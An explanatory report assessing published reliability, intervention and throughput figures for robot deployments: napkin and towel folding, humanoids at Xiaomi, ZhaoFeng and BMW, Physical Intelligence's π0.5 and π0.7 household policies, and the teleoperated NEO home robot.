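In April 2025 the Californian company Dyna Robotics announced that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours without human intervention. A pair of fixed arms took each cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports a total of more than 850 napkins and a success rate of 99.4%. The earlier *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’* (Allinson, 2025) reports more than 700. The two totals are compatible, but they may describe different runs.

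At a success rate of 99.4%, the robot folded about five of the day's 850 napkins badly. None of them had to stop the robot, because a crooked napkin goes into the bin like any other and doesn't affect the next one. The errors therefore don't accumulate, and someone can refold the five later in a minute or two.

Mistakes matter more in packing customer orders than in folding napkins, because each one could mean an angry customer and a return. At Ultra's 165 items an hour, an error rate of 0.6% would produce about one faulty item an hour. Ultra therefore has people step in during the work to make sure that orders are correct. Dyna's robot needed no interventions partly because nobody had to correct a bad napkin at once, so its better figures do not show that its policy is better than Ultra's.

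The run would have stopped if the robot had reached a state from which it could not continue, such as having several napkins stuck together in its grippers. According to Allinson, Dyna's earlier models typically became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person's help. To fix this, the company trained a reward model, a network that scores how well the work is going at each moment, much like the value function in Recap. The robot used those scores to explore different movements, learn from the better ones and recover from errors such as pulling several napkins off the stack. It first reached eight hours without help, then 24 hours at a low speed, and finally 24 hours at the published speed.

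Dyna's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours at 60% of a person's speed, according to the company's press release on RoboticsTomorrow (2025). If so, it did as much in a day as a person would in 14.4 hours. But the 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the napkin count. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need about a minute. A practised waiter can surely make four folds in a napkin in much less time than that. Dyna may have measured the 60% over a faster stretch, or compared the robot with an unusually careful person.

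More recently, the French company Gobano Robotics claimed that its robot folded white towels for 18 hours in a working industrial laundry, with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a person's throughput, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. Gobano's founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots "fail sometimes, but eventually get there", so the 99.5% may well include towels that took several attempts. Retries are fine for a laundry as long as the throughput figure includes the time they take.

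| Robot and job | Length of run | Reported figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave, mixed clothes | Not stated | 92% | Share of time without human control |
| Ultra, online orders | One full shift | 96.4% | "Autonomy", probably a share of time |
| Dyna, cloth napkins | 24 hours | 99.4% | Napkins folded to standard |
| Gobano, white towels | 18 hours | 99.5% | Towels folded to standard, possibly after retries |

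The order of these percentages mostly matches how varied the work is. Gobano's robot handles white towels and Dyna's handles napkins, while Weave's handles whatever clothes its customers wear.

### What outsiders can check

None of these results has been independently measured. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) describes the napkin run as an internal test. According to heise online, Dyna's robots have since started working in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day. That is encouraging, because hotels would be unlikely to keep a robot that needed constant help. But the success rate of over 99% in the same article also comes from internal tests, and the article doesn't report how often people have to intervene in the hotels.

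The method behind π*0.6 has had more scrutiny, since the paper appeared in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment makes sense and supports the conclusions, but they do not normally repeat experiments such as the 13 hours of espresso making. Construction Physics, which has no stake in these companies, recommends taking recent robot demonstrations, including those with the coffee and the chocolate boxes, with "a large grain of salt".

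Outside tests should become easier. Physical Intelligence has released the weights of its older π0.5 model, so anyone with a suitable robot can run it. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a trial service, opened on 13 October 2026, for its latest models. Customers upload recordings of a job, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and then run it over the internet on their own robots. They could therefore measure success and intervention rates themselves, on jobs that Physical Intelligence did not choose.

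Customers will still have to do much of the work that makes a robot reliable. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, points out that they must connect the model to their machines, test it on site and deal with its failures. Physical Intelligence has acknowledged connection problems in some early uses. When the policy runs on a distant computer, a network fault can stop a robot from receiving its next movements mid-task. A robot folding towels can hold still until the connection returns, but one pouring coffee has to put the cup down first.

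## Humanoid robots on factory lines

Dyna's napkin folder is a pair of arms fixed in one spot. A humanoid has similar arms on a body that can walk or roll, so it can fetch a part from a rack and carry it to a machine. Several carmakers and parts suppliers have put humanoids on working production lines, where they do simple jobs, loading parts into machines, moving them between stations or sorting them. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an account of humanoids in Chinese factories, it will be at least eight years before the robots take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production.

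The battery maker CATL claims to have gone further already. Rivière and Denain report that, by CATL's own figures, its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. This is probably harder than any job described below, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag.

### Why use a humanoid when a fixed arm is faster?

A fixed arm can complete a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while Kuavo, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Leju Robotics, takes 35 to 40. Small and medium-sized manufacturers might still want the humanoid, according to City News Service, because they often change what a line makes. A conventional arm does not adapt directly when its tools change, so people still load many machines by hand. Ordinary arms also struggle with soft packages. A humanoid could in principle learn to handle the new part and work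 in the same spot as the person it replaces.

Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, wants robots that can also move between jobs. He tells Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, that demand shifts from one part of a factory to another and that a fleet of robots should be able to follow it. At BMW, one job of his company's wheeled humanoid, AEON, is to pick up a spoiler on one line and carry it about 30 metres to another. An arm bolted to the floor cannot do that, though an arm and a cart might.

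Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* relays his comment from the New York Times and adds that General Motors' product chief thinks hands are useful in a factory but is not convinced about legs. Rivière and Denain likewise found that the human form is rarely the best for an industrial job.

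Flexibility is a reason to use humanoid robots only if they change jobs. In the deployments with the most detailed figures, they have mostly repeated one job at one station, which is the kind of work that suits a fixed arm best.

Robots on a production line also collect training data. City News Service reports that a model trained only in simulation scores 30 to 60, and that recordings from practice sites raise the score to about 80. It says a success rate above 98% requires data from the line itself, with its oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts. The article does not explain these scores, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest a good reason for a maker to put a robot on a real line long before its labour is worth the cost.

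### Xiaomi's nut-loading station

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, tried two humanoids at its Beijing car plant in March 2026. They worked at a station that installs self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread as they go in. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* reports three consecutive hours of autonomous work and a 90.2% success rate for installing nuts on both sides of the station at once. The robots kept up with the line's fastest pace, one cycle every 76 seconds.

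Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so roughly 14 failed, or one every 13 minutes. With so few cycles, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 84% to 94%. A cycle counted as a success only if both sides were right, which is a fairly strict standard. If mistakes on the two sides were independent, each side succeeded about 95% of the time.

By July the success rate at this station had reached 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robots had also started two new jobs, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding empty parts bins, each with 90% success.

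| At 76 seconds per cycle | Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, March 2026 | 90.2% | 13 minutes | 37 |
| Robots, July 2026 | 98% | 63 minutes | 8 |
| Human workers | 99% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 4 |

The robots' failure rate fell almost fivefold in four months. Xiaomi described the remaining gap between the robots and its human workers as one percentage point, but the robots still fail twice as often as the workers.

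One failure an hour per robot would be manageable in a laundry, where one helper spending three minutes on each fix could look after about 20 such robots. But on an assembly line, a three-minute fix lasts longer than two cycles, and the stations after it have to wait unless there is a stock of finished parts between them. Failures at different stations also add up. If a car passed through 20 stations in a row, each with a 98% success rate, only about two cars in three would get through without a failure.

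All of this assumes that the robots still worked at 76 seconds per cycle in July, which Xiaomi did not confirm. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts with the 98% figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the robots retried the failed 2% themselves or a person stepped in, how long a robot runs between charges, or whether it runs on its battery at all.

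### Leju's robots at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel hub bearings, uses 15 of Leju's Kuavo robots at 15 workstations to load more than ten types of part. City News Service reports that after a year the robots had accumulated around 1,000 hours of runtime and produced over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%.

The article does not say whether the 1,000 hours are for each robot or for all of them together, which makes a large difference to how much the robots worked. The number of parts leaves little doubt about which is meant.

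| If 1,000 hours is the runtime of | Parts per robot-hour | One part every | Hours per robot in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 robots together | 60 | 1 minute | 67 |
| Each robot | 4 | 15 minutes | 1,000 |

A Kuavo needs 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours, it would have been idle for about 96% of that time. If the 1,000 hours are the total for the whole group, the robots loaded one part per minute of running time, which is much more plausible. The figure is therefore almost certainly a group total, which would mean that the average robot ran for 67 hours in a year, less than two working weeks. Even allowing for robots that arrived late in the year and lowered the average, that is too little for regular shift work.

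The output is small on either reading. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, so one person could load the 15 robots' combined total of 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks of work, if the machines being loaded could keep up.

Orient Securities (2026), in its listing recommendation for Leju, reports that Leju sold 577 Kuavo robots in 2025 for about 178 million yuan, or roughly 308,000 yuan each. At that average price, 15 of them would cost about 4.6 million yuan. ZhaoFeng may have paid much less, since it helped Leju develop the robots, but six weeks of labour a year would not justify anything near this price.

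A success rate just above 98% allows for up to 1,200 failures in 60,000 parts, or a little more than one per hour of runtime. City News Service does not report how many of these failures needed a person to intervene. It reports that the robots' mean time between failures met the required standard, but gives neither the time nor the standard.

ZhaoFeng is also exploring using humanoid robots to calibrate positions outside working hours on a line with 26 to 28 workstations. City News Service reports that this could add two to three hours of production a day. This use suits slow robots better because nobody is waiting for them then, so it hardly matters if they take twice as long as a person.

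### Figure's robots at BMW

The American company Figure AI has published more about its work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, than most makers publish about any factory. Its Figure 02 robots worked there for 11 months in a project that ended in 2025. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. In each cycle, the robot had to place three parts within 5 millimetres of the right position in about two seconds.

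Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* states the company's targets but reports its results only as totals.

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | Above 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |
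| Total runtime | None given | Over 1,250 hours |
| Total parts loaded | None given | Over 90,000 |

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged 150 seconds of runtime per cycle, compared with a target of 84. They therefore either worked more slowly than required or spent more than 40% of the time waiting, perhaps because the line had stopped or was running slowly.

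The accuracy and intervention targets are hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle has about 430 cycles, so a 99% success rate would leave about four failed cycles. To finish the shift without interventions, the robot would have to notice and correct all four itself. Figure AI writes that it logged every intervention, so it could publish the total.

BMW Group, the customer, confirms Figure AI's totals in its own announcement. It also writes that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and supported production for ten months. Ten months of such shifts would come to well over 2,000 hours. The reported 1,250 hours would fill only 125 shifts, or about six months, which matches Figure AI's mention of "six months of daily runtime". Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) attributes the hours to two robots, so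 each may have worked only about half of them.

In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure AI's chief executive, wrote that a "fleet" of his robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. An independent report, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025), contradicts this claim. It cites a BMW spokesman who said that only one robot was working at a time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. The work moved into live production in March, still with one robot doing one task. BMW declined to comment on the difference between the two accounts, and Figure AI did not reply. The report came out in April, so it cannot be used to check the project's final totals.

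BMW has since given the newer Figure 03 a different job at the same plant. *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka) describes how the robot takes parts that arrive unsorted in large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order workers will need them. In August 2026, BMW's head of logistics at Spartanburg told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", though improving quickly.

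### What the body limits

Factory robots repeat the same movements thousands of times, so small hardware weaknesses show up quickly. In Figure AI's Figure 02 robot, the forearm failed more often than any other part. It has to fit electronics and the mechanism that moves the wrist in three directions into a narrow space that is hard to cool. A circuit board in the forearm relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and some cables bent as the wrist moved. For Figure 03, engineers removed the board and the moving cables and connected each motor's controller directly to the computer. Figure AI calls the number of hardware failures "minimal" but does not give the number.

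The motors in every joint heat up under load, and a slim arm or leg has little metal and surface area to carry the heat away. If a joint gets too hot, the robot has to work more gently or stop. Orient Securities lists cooling among Leju's core technologies because the joints need it to sustain high power for long periods.

A fixed arm runs on mains power, while a humanoid carries a battery and, if it has legs, uses part of its charge to stay upright. The accounts of Xiaomi, ZhaoFeng and Spartanburg omit how long the robots ran between charges. Charging need not involve a person, but it takes extra robots to cover for those that are charging. If each robot worked for four hours and then charged for one, keeping four stations running around the clock would take five robots. Figure 03 charges wirelessly, which its maker hopes will keep it available for more of the day.

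Oil makes metal parts slippery, so the same grip force holds less weight, and gripping harder strains the robot's fingers. When the Kuavo robots first came to ZhaoFeng, they could not hold parts steadily. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the grip force and the software, before they could reliably hold parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres. In the laboratory, success rates above 95% had been feasible without this practice and adjustment.

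Legs also have disadvantages. Figure AI estimates that its robots took 1.2 million steps at BMW and covered more than 200 miles, or about 40 steps and 11 metres per car. An arm that could reach both the rack and the fixture would not need to walk. An ordinary emergency stop can also make a walking robot fall.

Slow movement matters more on a line than in most of the workplaces described so far. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for low speed by working 20 hours a day. At 37.5 seconds per part, Kuavo would load 1,920 parts in 20 hours, as many as a worker who takes 15 seconds per part would load in eight. Longer hours are enough for a machine with its own stock of parts, but they don't help at a station that has to pass on a part every 76 or 84 seconds, because a robot that misses the deadline slows down everyone after it.

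### Working deployments or long trials?

Figure AI's chief executive said the BMW project had "proved that humanoids are no longer lab experiments". Results from several factories give this claim some support. The robots at Spartanburg handled parts for more than 30,000 cars, and those at ZhaoFeng produced real bearings. Xiaomi's robots kept pace with a working line and then received more jobs. BMW returned to the same supplier for a second project, which it probably would not have done if the first had caused much trouble.

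But the companies that run the factories mostly describe these projects as trials. BMW calls its Spartanburg project a pilot. It assesses new robots on paper, then tests them in a laboratory, and then runs a short trial in a plant before starting a pilot. AEON was due to start its pilot in Leipzig in summer 2026. Xiaomi presented its March run as an "internship", according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026).

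Leju's listing document is more cautious than either. It warns investors that humanoid makers' orders still come mainly from research and education, commercial services and data collection, and that large-scale, sustainable use in industry has yet to develop. This admission deserves more weight than Leju's success rates, because a company that wants to sell shares has an incentive to make its market sound mature.

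All three projects therefore seem more fairly described as extended trials. The robots did real work, but they did little of it at ZhaoFeng and averaged well below the required pace at Spartanburg. A trial can still be a good investment if, like these, it produces training data or reveals that the robots' forearms break.

Robert says his company cares most about two measures, cycle time and human intervention. Xiaomi's robots have kept up with a production line's cycle time for at least three hours, while Kuavo and Figure 03 are still slower than people. None of the three projects has published figures on human intervention, so it is unknown whether any of these robots could work an ordinary shift without someone nearby.

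## Household robots in unfamiliar homes

Factories and warehouses can arrange their floors, shelves and lighting to suit a robot, but few families will do that with their kitchens. Robot vacuum cleaners have still worked unsupervised in millions of homes for more than twenty years, because their task is narrow and their mistakes do little harm. Most other chores are more varied, and mistakes in them do more harm.

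### Why vacuum cleaners need no supervision

A robot vacuum cleaner only has to cover the floor with its brushes turning. It does not have to grasp anything or identify what objects are used for. Early models drove until they bumped into something, then turned and drove in another direction, while sensors underneath kept them from falling down the stairs. Newer ones map the rooms, clean in rows and return to a dock to charge.

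A robot vacuum's next run fixes most of its mistakes. If it misses a random 5% of the floor each time, only 0.25% is still dirty after two runs, though a corner its brushes can't reach stays dirty however often it runs. If it gets caught on a cable, it stops and can wait for hours without endangering anyone. The worst common accident is probably driving through a pet's mess and spreading it around the house. The owner also does some of the robot's work by picking up socks and cables beforehand.

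Errors matter much more when a robot handles dishes, because it can't fix a broken dish by trying again. A robot that puts away 30 dishes a day and breaks one in 1,000 breaks about one a month.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods built around one narrow skill already work in entirely new homes but do not readily extend to the full range of chores. The paper describes a policy meant to cover more of that range, developed by Physical Intelligence, the company behind the espresso-making robot described above.

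### Five ways in which a chore can be new

Generalisation means succeeding at something that was not in the training data. Suppose a robot has learned to load the dishwasher in one kitchen.

| Kind of generalisation | What the robot might face next |
|---|---|
| Object | A wine glass, when it has only handled plates and mugs |
| Place | A neighbour's kitchen, with a different dishwasher on the other side of the sink |
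| Starting state | The usual plates, but in a pile and stuck together with dried sauce |
| Task | Unloading the dishwasher, or scrubbing a pan by hand |
| Robot body | The same job with longer arms or a different gripper |

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. A robot may load any plate in its own kitchen but fail in another because it has learned where the dishwasher stands rather than what a dishwasher looks like. A robot that can load the dishwasher in fifty kitchens may be unable to unload one because it has never lifted a clean glass off a rack. Test teams can easily overlook starting states because they tend to lay out the objects in much the same way before each attempt.

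A company that says its robot "generalises" may have tested only one of the five. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 mainly in new places and with new objects. Its tests of the successor, π0.7, also included new tasks and a new robot body.

### π0.5 in homes it had not seen

π0.5 controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training included about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other sources, such as robots in laboratories, captioned pictures from the web, and stationary arms in a wider range of homes, which the team could reach because the arms were light and easy to carry. The second phase added recordings of people telling a robot what to do step by step.

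The team tested the policy in three real homes that were not in this data, and in mock kitchens and bedrooms where the team could repeat the same set-up for each version of the policy. The robot received an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink" and had to work out the steps itself. Each task typically took two to five minutes, and the team normally made ten attempts per task.

The scores give partial credit. In the dishes task, for example, the robot gets one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink. A robot that picks up all four but gets only two into the sink scores 75%, although someone still has to finish the job. Black and colleagues report that the robot consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket in all three real homes. They also excluded attempts that ended early because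 of robot faults, time limits or other causes. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing two policies, but a household would count a breakdown halfway through the dishes as a failure.

The team tested how much variety the training needs by training versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so having more data could not explain a better result. Average performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well on average as a comparison policy that had trained in the test rooms.

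This result is encouraging because it suggests that a robot may not need to practise in each customer's home. But the comparison covers only four tasks, all of which were in the training data. The comparison policy was not perfect, so matching it does not make a robot reliable. The policy also did much worse without the other sources of data, even when it had trained in the test rooms.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, gives figures for a test with kinds of object that were not in the robot data. The robot had to pick a named item, such as a funnel or safety goggles, from five and put it in a drawer.

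| Training data | Correct item chosen | Item put in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary arms in other homes | 33% | 31% |

A robot that picked at random would choose correctly about 20% of the time, so the policy in the last row had learned very little about names. The full policy succeeded 83% of the time with familiar kinds of object, less often than with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar objects were probably just easier to handle, since their test used only the drawer, while the test with familiar objects also used the sink.

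Many of the robot's failures were on things a person would find trivial. It couldn't work out some drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. When it wiped up a spill, its arm could block the camera's view of the liquid. Sometimes it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The policy's commands also went to the motors without a separate check for collisions, which is acceptable with engineers standing by but less so around a toddler.

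### What changed in π0.7

Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, and its two main parts are the same size as those of π*0.6, described above. The larger changes are in what the policy receives with each training example.

Earlier versions received a short description of the task. Physical Intelligence's paper lists several additions:

- More detailed instructions for each step, such as "open the fridge door".
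- Labels for how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch.
- A label for how the commands control the arm, by joint angles or by the position of the gripper.
- Pictures of what each camera should show a few seconds later, or at the end of the step.

As in Recap, the labels let the policy learn from failed attempts and slow demonstrations without imitating them. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. In a test on laundry folding, policies trained without these labels could get worse as the engineers added lower-quality recordings, while policies trained with them kept improving.

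The pictures come from a second model with 14 billion parameters, which started out as a general image generator and editor. Given the current camera views and the next instruction, it draws how the scene should look once the robot has carried out that step. The pictures can show the policy where to grip a handle, which a short instruction doesn't specify. The model draws new pictures when the instruction changes, or after four seconds at most.

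The policy runs on an H100, a graphics processor made for data centres, and generating the pictures in 1.25 seconds takes four H100s. A household robot would have to use such processors over a network or run smaller models.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence tested a robot on several kitchen tasks for which it had collected no demonstrations. In the best-known one, the robot had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato in the basket and close the fryer. When told only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's web page. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions.

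The company then searched its training data for air fryers. It found two episodes from a home in which a robot closed one, and some recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* found that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. This is most of the test, except that the test used a sweet potato instead of a bottle. Together with the episodes of closing the fryer, the training data included every stage of the job.

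This weakens the claim that the task was new. However, the robot could not simply have copied the DROID recordings, because they show a different arm, and the same joint movements would not have worked on the mobile robot in the test. The test therefore seems better evidence of generalisation to a new robot body than to a new task.

Physical Intelligence concedes that nobody can be sure which tasks are absent from such a large collection. It argues that this matters little in practice, since a user only cares whether the robot can do the job on request. That is fair when the robot succeeds, but predicting whether it can also use a pressure cooker requires knowing how much its success depended on having seen something similar.

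### From 5% to 95% by rewording

A widely repeated claim about π0.7 is that better wording raised its success rate with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. The figures come from Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, in an April 2026 TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished. She said an early experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and the team then spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task. The text of the company's paper doesn't mention this comparison, and Shi didn't give the number of attempts or either wording, so the claim is best read as a first-hand anecdote.

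If the account is accurate, the robot did not learn any new movements from the rewording. The policy did not change, so it must already have been able to open the drawer and place the potato. The people planned the order of the steps and knew, or found out, which phrases would make the policy select the right movements.

How much this counts against the robot's autonomy depends on when the person does it. Half an hour of rewording counts little against it if the same text then works every day in every kitchen. Live coaching takes as much attention as continuous watching, because someone has to choose each instruction during a task that can last five minutes.

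Physical Intelligence trained a separate planning policy on the instructions from coached attempts, so that the policy could instruct the robot in place of the human coach. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this planner as with a person. Someone still has to teach each new task, but they can do it by talking to the robot instead of teleoperating it hundreds of times.

It remains unclear how well instructions that work with one appliance would work with others or in different kitchens. The team could revise its wording after watching the robot fail with a particular appliance, but a customer at home may lack the patience to do this or not know which words to try. A fairer test would settle the wording first, then use it with other air fryers in other kitchens. A harder test would use instructions from people who had never seen the robot. Sergey Levine, the company's co-founder,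 told TechCrunch that the robot cannot make toast when someone simply asks for it, but tends to do well when someone walks it through the steps.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

The clearest test of π0.7 on a new robot body was folding laundry with a pair of UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial machines. The training data included these arms doing other jobs and a smaller, lighter robot folding laundry, but not UR5e arms folding laundry. People operating the smaller robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits their shape and position better.

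The policy folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. For comparison, Physical Intelligence asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience with various robots, to fold a shirt with the UR5e for the first time. Each made three attempts without practising first. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9%, against the policy's 85.6%).

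In this comparison, π0.7 transferred a delicate skill about as well as experts did on their first tries. This does not mean it folds as well as a person, who would use two hands and succeed almost every time. The experts also made only thirty attempts. At a success rate of about 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%, so they may have been noticeably better or worse than the robot. Each shirt started flat on the table, which is much easier than pulling one from a basket.

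Across its experiments, the company reports success rates that often exceed 90% for familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. At those rates, a household robot that did ten new chores a day would fail at two to four of them. If it did ten familiar chores a day at 90%, it would still fail at one. Whether a family would tolerate this depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a crooked towel to a pan left on the stove.

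### What wider use would require

More varied training data helps robots do unfamiliar tasks. When Physical Intelligence removed the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 performed much worse on short unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% reduced performance far less, so the drop came from the missing variety, not the smaller amount of data.

Each family has its own rules about where things go, so a household robot also has to follow instructions that contradict its training. In the training data, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. When testers asked for the opposite, π0.7 complied far more often than its predecessors, which tended to do what they had been trained to do. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions better than the earlier models did.

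The evidence on memory covers only short periods. π0.7 receives up to six past images from each camera, taken a second apart, and its planner also receives a list of the steps so far. With this information, it could put exactly two scoops of beans in a grinder, or give each of three mugs one turn on a coffee machine, about as well as models fine-tuned for such jobs. A household robot would also have to remember for months which cupboard the colander belongs in. Black and colleagues say π0.5 would need more memory to move between rooms and to remember where things are stored.

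As in warehouses, it is less clear whether a robot needs a sense of touch. π0.7 uses only camera images and joint positions, yet peels vegetables about as well as models trained for that one job. NEO, the home robot discussed below, has touch sensors in its hands and can control how much force they apply. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) cautions that robots with such hands still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores.

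Planning works well for familiar chores. In one experiment, π0.5 scored higher when it chose its own next steps than when an expert chose them, because it had learned to choose steps it could carry out well. GPT-4, a general language model with no training on robot data, did worst in the same role. For unfamiliar chores, as with the air fryer, π0.7 still needs someone to give it a plan or teach it one beforehand.

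Most of the evidence on recovery is video. Physical Intelligence filmed people interfering with π0.5 as it worked, and the robot adapted and carried on. But a robot that repeatedly opens and closes drawers keeps acting without making progress. A robot vacuum stuck in this way wastes some battery charge, while a robot working at a stove might burn the food.

### Tests by outsiders

All the results above come from Physical Intelligence, which mostly compared its policies with its own earlier ones. The team told TechCrunch that robotics has no real standard benchmarks, which makes outside confirmation difficult. There have been some attempts to fill this gap.

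RoboArena, a project by a group of universities, has people at several laboratories compare pairs of policies on the same type of robot arm, without knowing which policy is which. Each evaluator chooses the task and the scene, so no company can tune its policy to a known test. The result is a ranking, and even the top policy may fail often. The tests also use one arm at a table, so they are little evidence of how well a robot would work through a whole house.

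The BEHAVIOR challenge tests longer chores, but in simulation. Its 2025 round had 50 household tasks, for which the organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. This is a poor result even for familiar chores, since every task had its own demonstrations. A simulated robot can fail for reasons that would not arise in a real kitchen, so the score is not a direct estimate of the success rate at home. It still gives a fuller picture than films of single successes, because it covers all 50 tasks, including those the robot never managed.

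### NEO and the person in the headset

The best-known humanoid on sale for homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is about 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and wears a knitted suit. Synthetic tendons move its limbs, which makes it quieter than a robot with gears and limits the force it can exert by accident. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

1X (2026) claims that it sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 NEO robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. Buyers can reserve a NEO with a refundable $200 deposit, so many of these sales may only be reservations. The company opened its factory in Hayward, California, in April 2026. The first robots went to its own laboratory and internal home tests, and it planned to start delivering to customers before the end of the year. In July, Mielnik (2026) still expected NEO to reach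 American homes only at the end of 2026.

How much NEO can do alone is uncertain. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that it will arrive able to do a number of common chores. For anything else, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee uses a virtual reality headset to control the robot and teach it the job. Mielnik, however, says operators will control the robot at first because it cannot yet work fully autonomously. Both accounts could be right if NEO does its standard chores so poorly that operators often have to take over.

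The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. A teleoperator controlled everything the robot did, according to SlashGear. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has since said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. The newspaper's test predates the factory, and software can improve a lot in a year. But the test is better evidence than Børnich's prediction until someone outside the company tests a production robot in an ordinary home.

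Teleoperation also limits how fast the business can grow. If each of 10,000 robots needed one hour of remote control a week, 1X would need about 250 full-time operators. At one hour a day, it would need 1,750, and the service would look more like remote domestic work than automation. Teleoperation makes most sense as a temporary arrangement, in which each session produces training data that reduces the need for later sessions.

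It also means that a stranger can look around the owner's home. NEO has wide-angle cameras and four microphones, and it can remember where people leave things such as keys. According to SlashGear, owners can set areas that the robot may not enter and have faces blurred in the operator's view. These measures are sensible, but blurring a face doesn't hide a letter on the table or a box of medicine, and a robot that may not enter the bedroom cannot make the bed. A vacuum cleaner with a camera raises similar concerns, but it can clean without a person looking through the camera.

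A robot that depends on a remote operator also needs to respond safely when the connection drops. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its operator disconnected. A similar fall in a living room could injure a child or a dog beside the robot.

### Will more data of this kind be enough?

Levine argues that robot policies now gain disproportionately from more data. A policy that can only repeat what it has seen needs new data for every task, but one that can recombine skills may use each new skill in many tasks. Its abilities therefore grow "more than linearly with the amount of data", he told TechCrunch. The π0.5 experiment partly supports him, since training on data from about 100 locations was enough to match training in the test rooms. π0.7's quality labels also help, because they make cheap, imperfect recordings useful.

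Sceptics reply that language models learned from the whole internet, and no comparable collection of robot movements exists. The Decoder also questions the measurements, because what looks like recombination may partly be recall of similar recordings. Even Black and colleagues think it infeasible to cover every plausible household situation by collecting more robot data alone, so they drew on many other sources.

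Much depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as data grows, which neither side can yet measure well. Suppose a robot fails at 20% of its chores and its owners would accept 1%. The robot needs 400 times as much data if quadrupling the data halves the failure rate, but about 21,000 times as much if each halving takes ten times the data.

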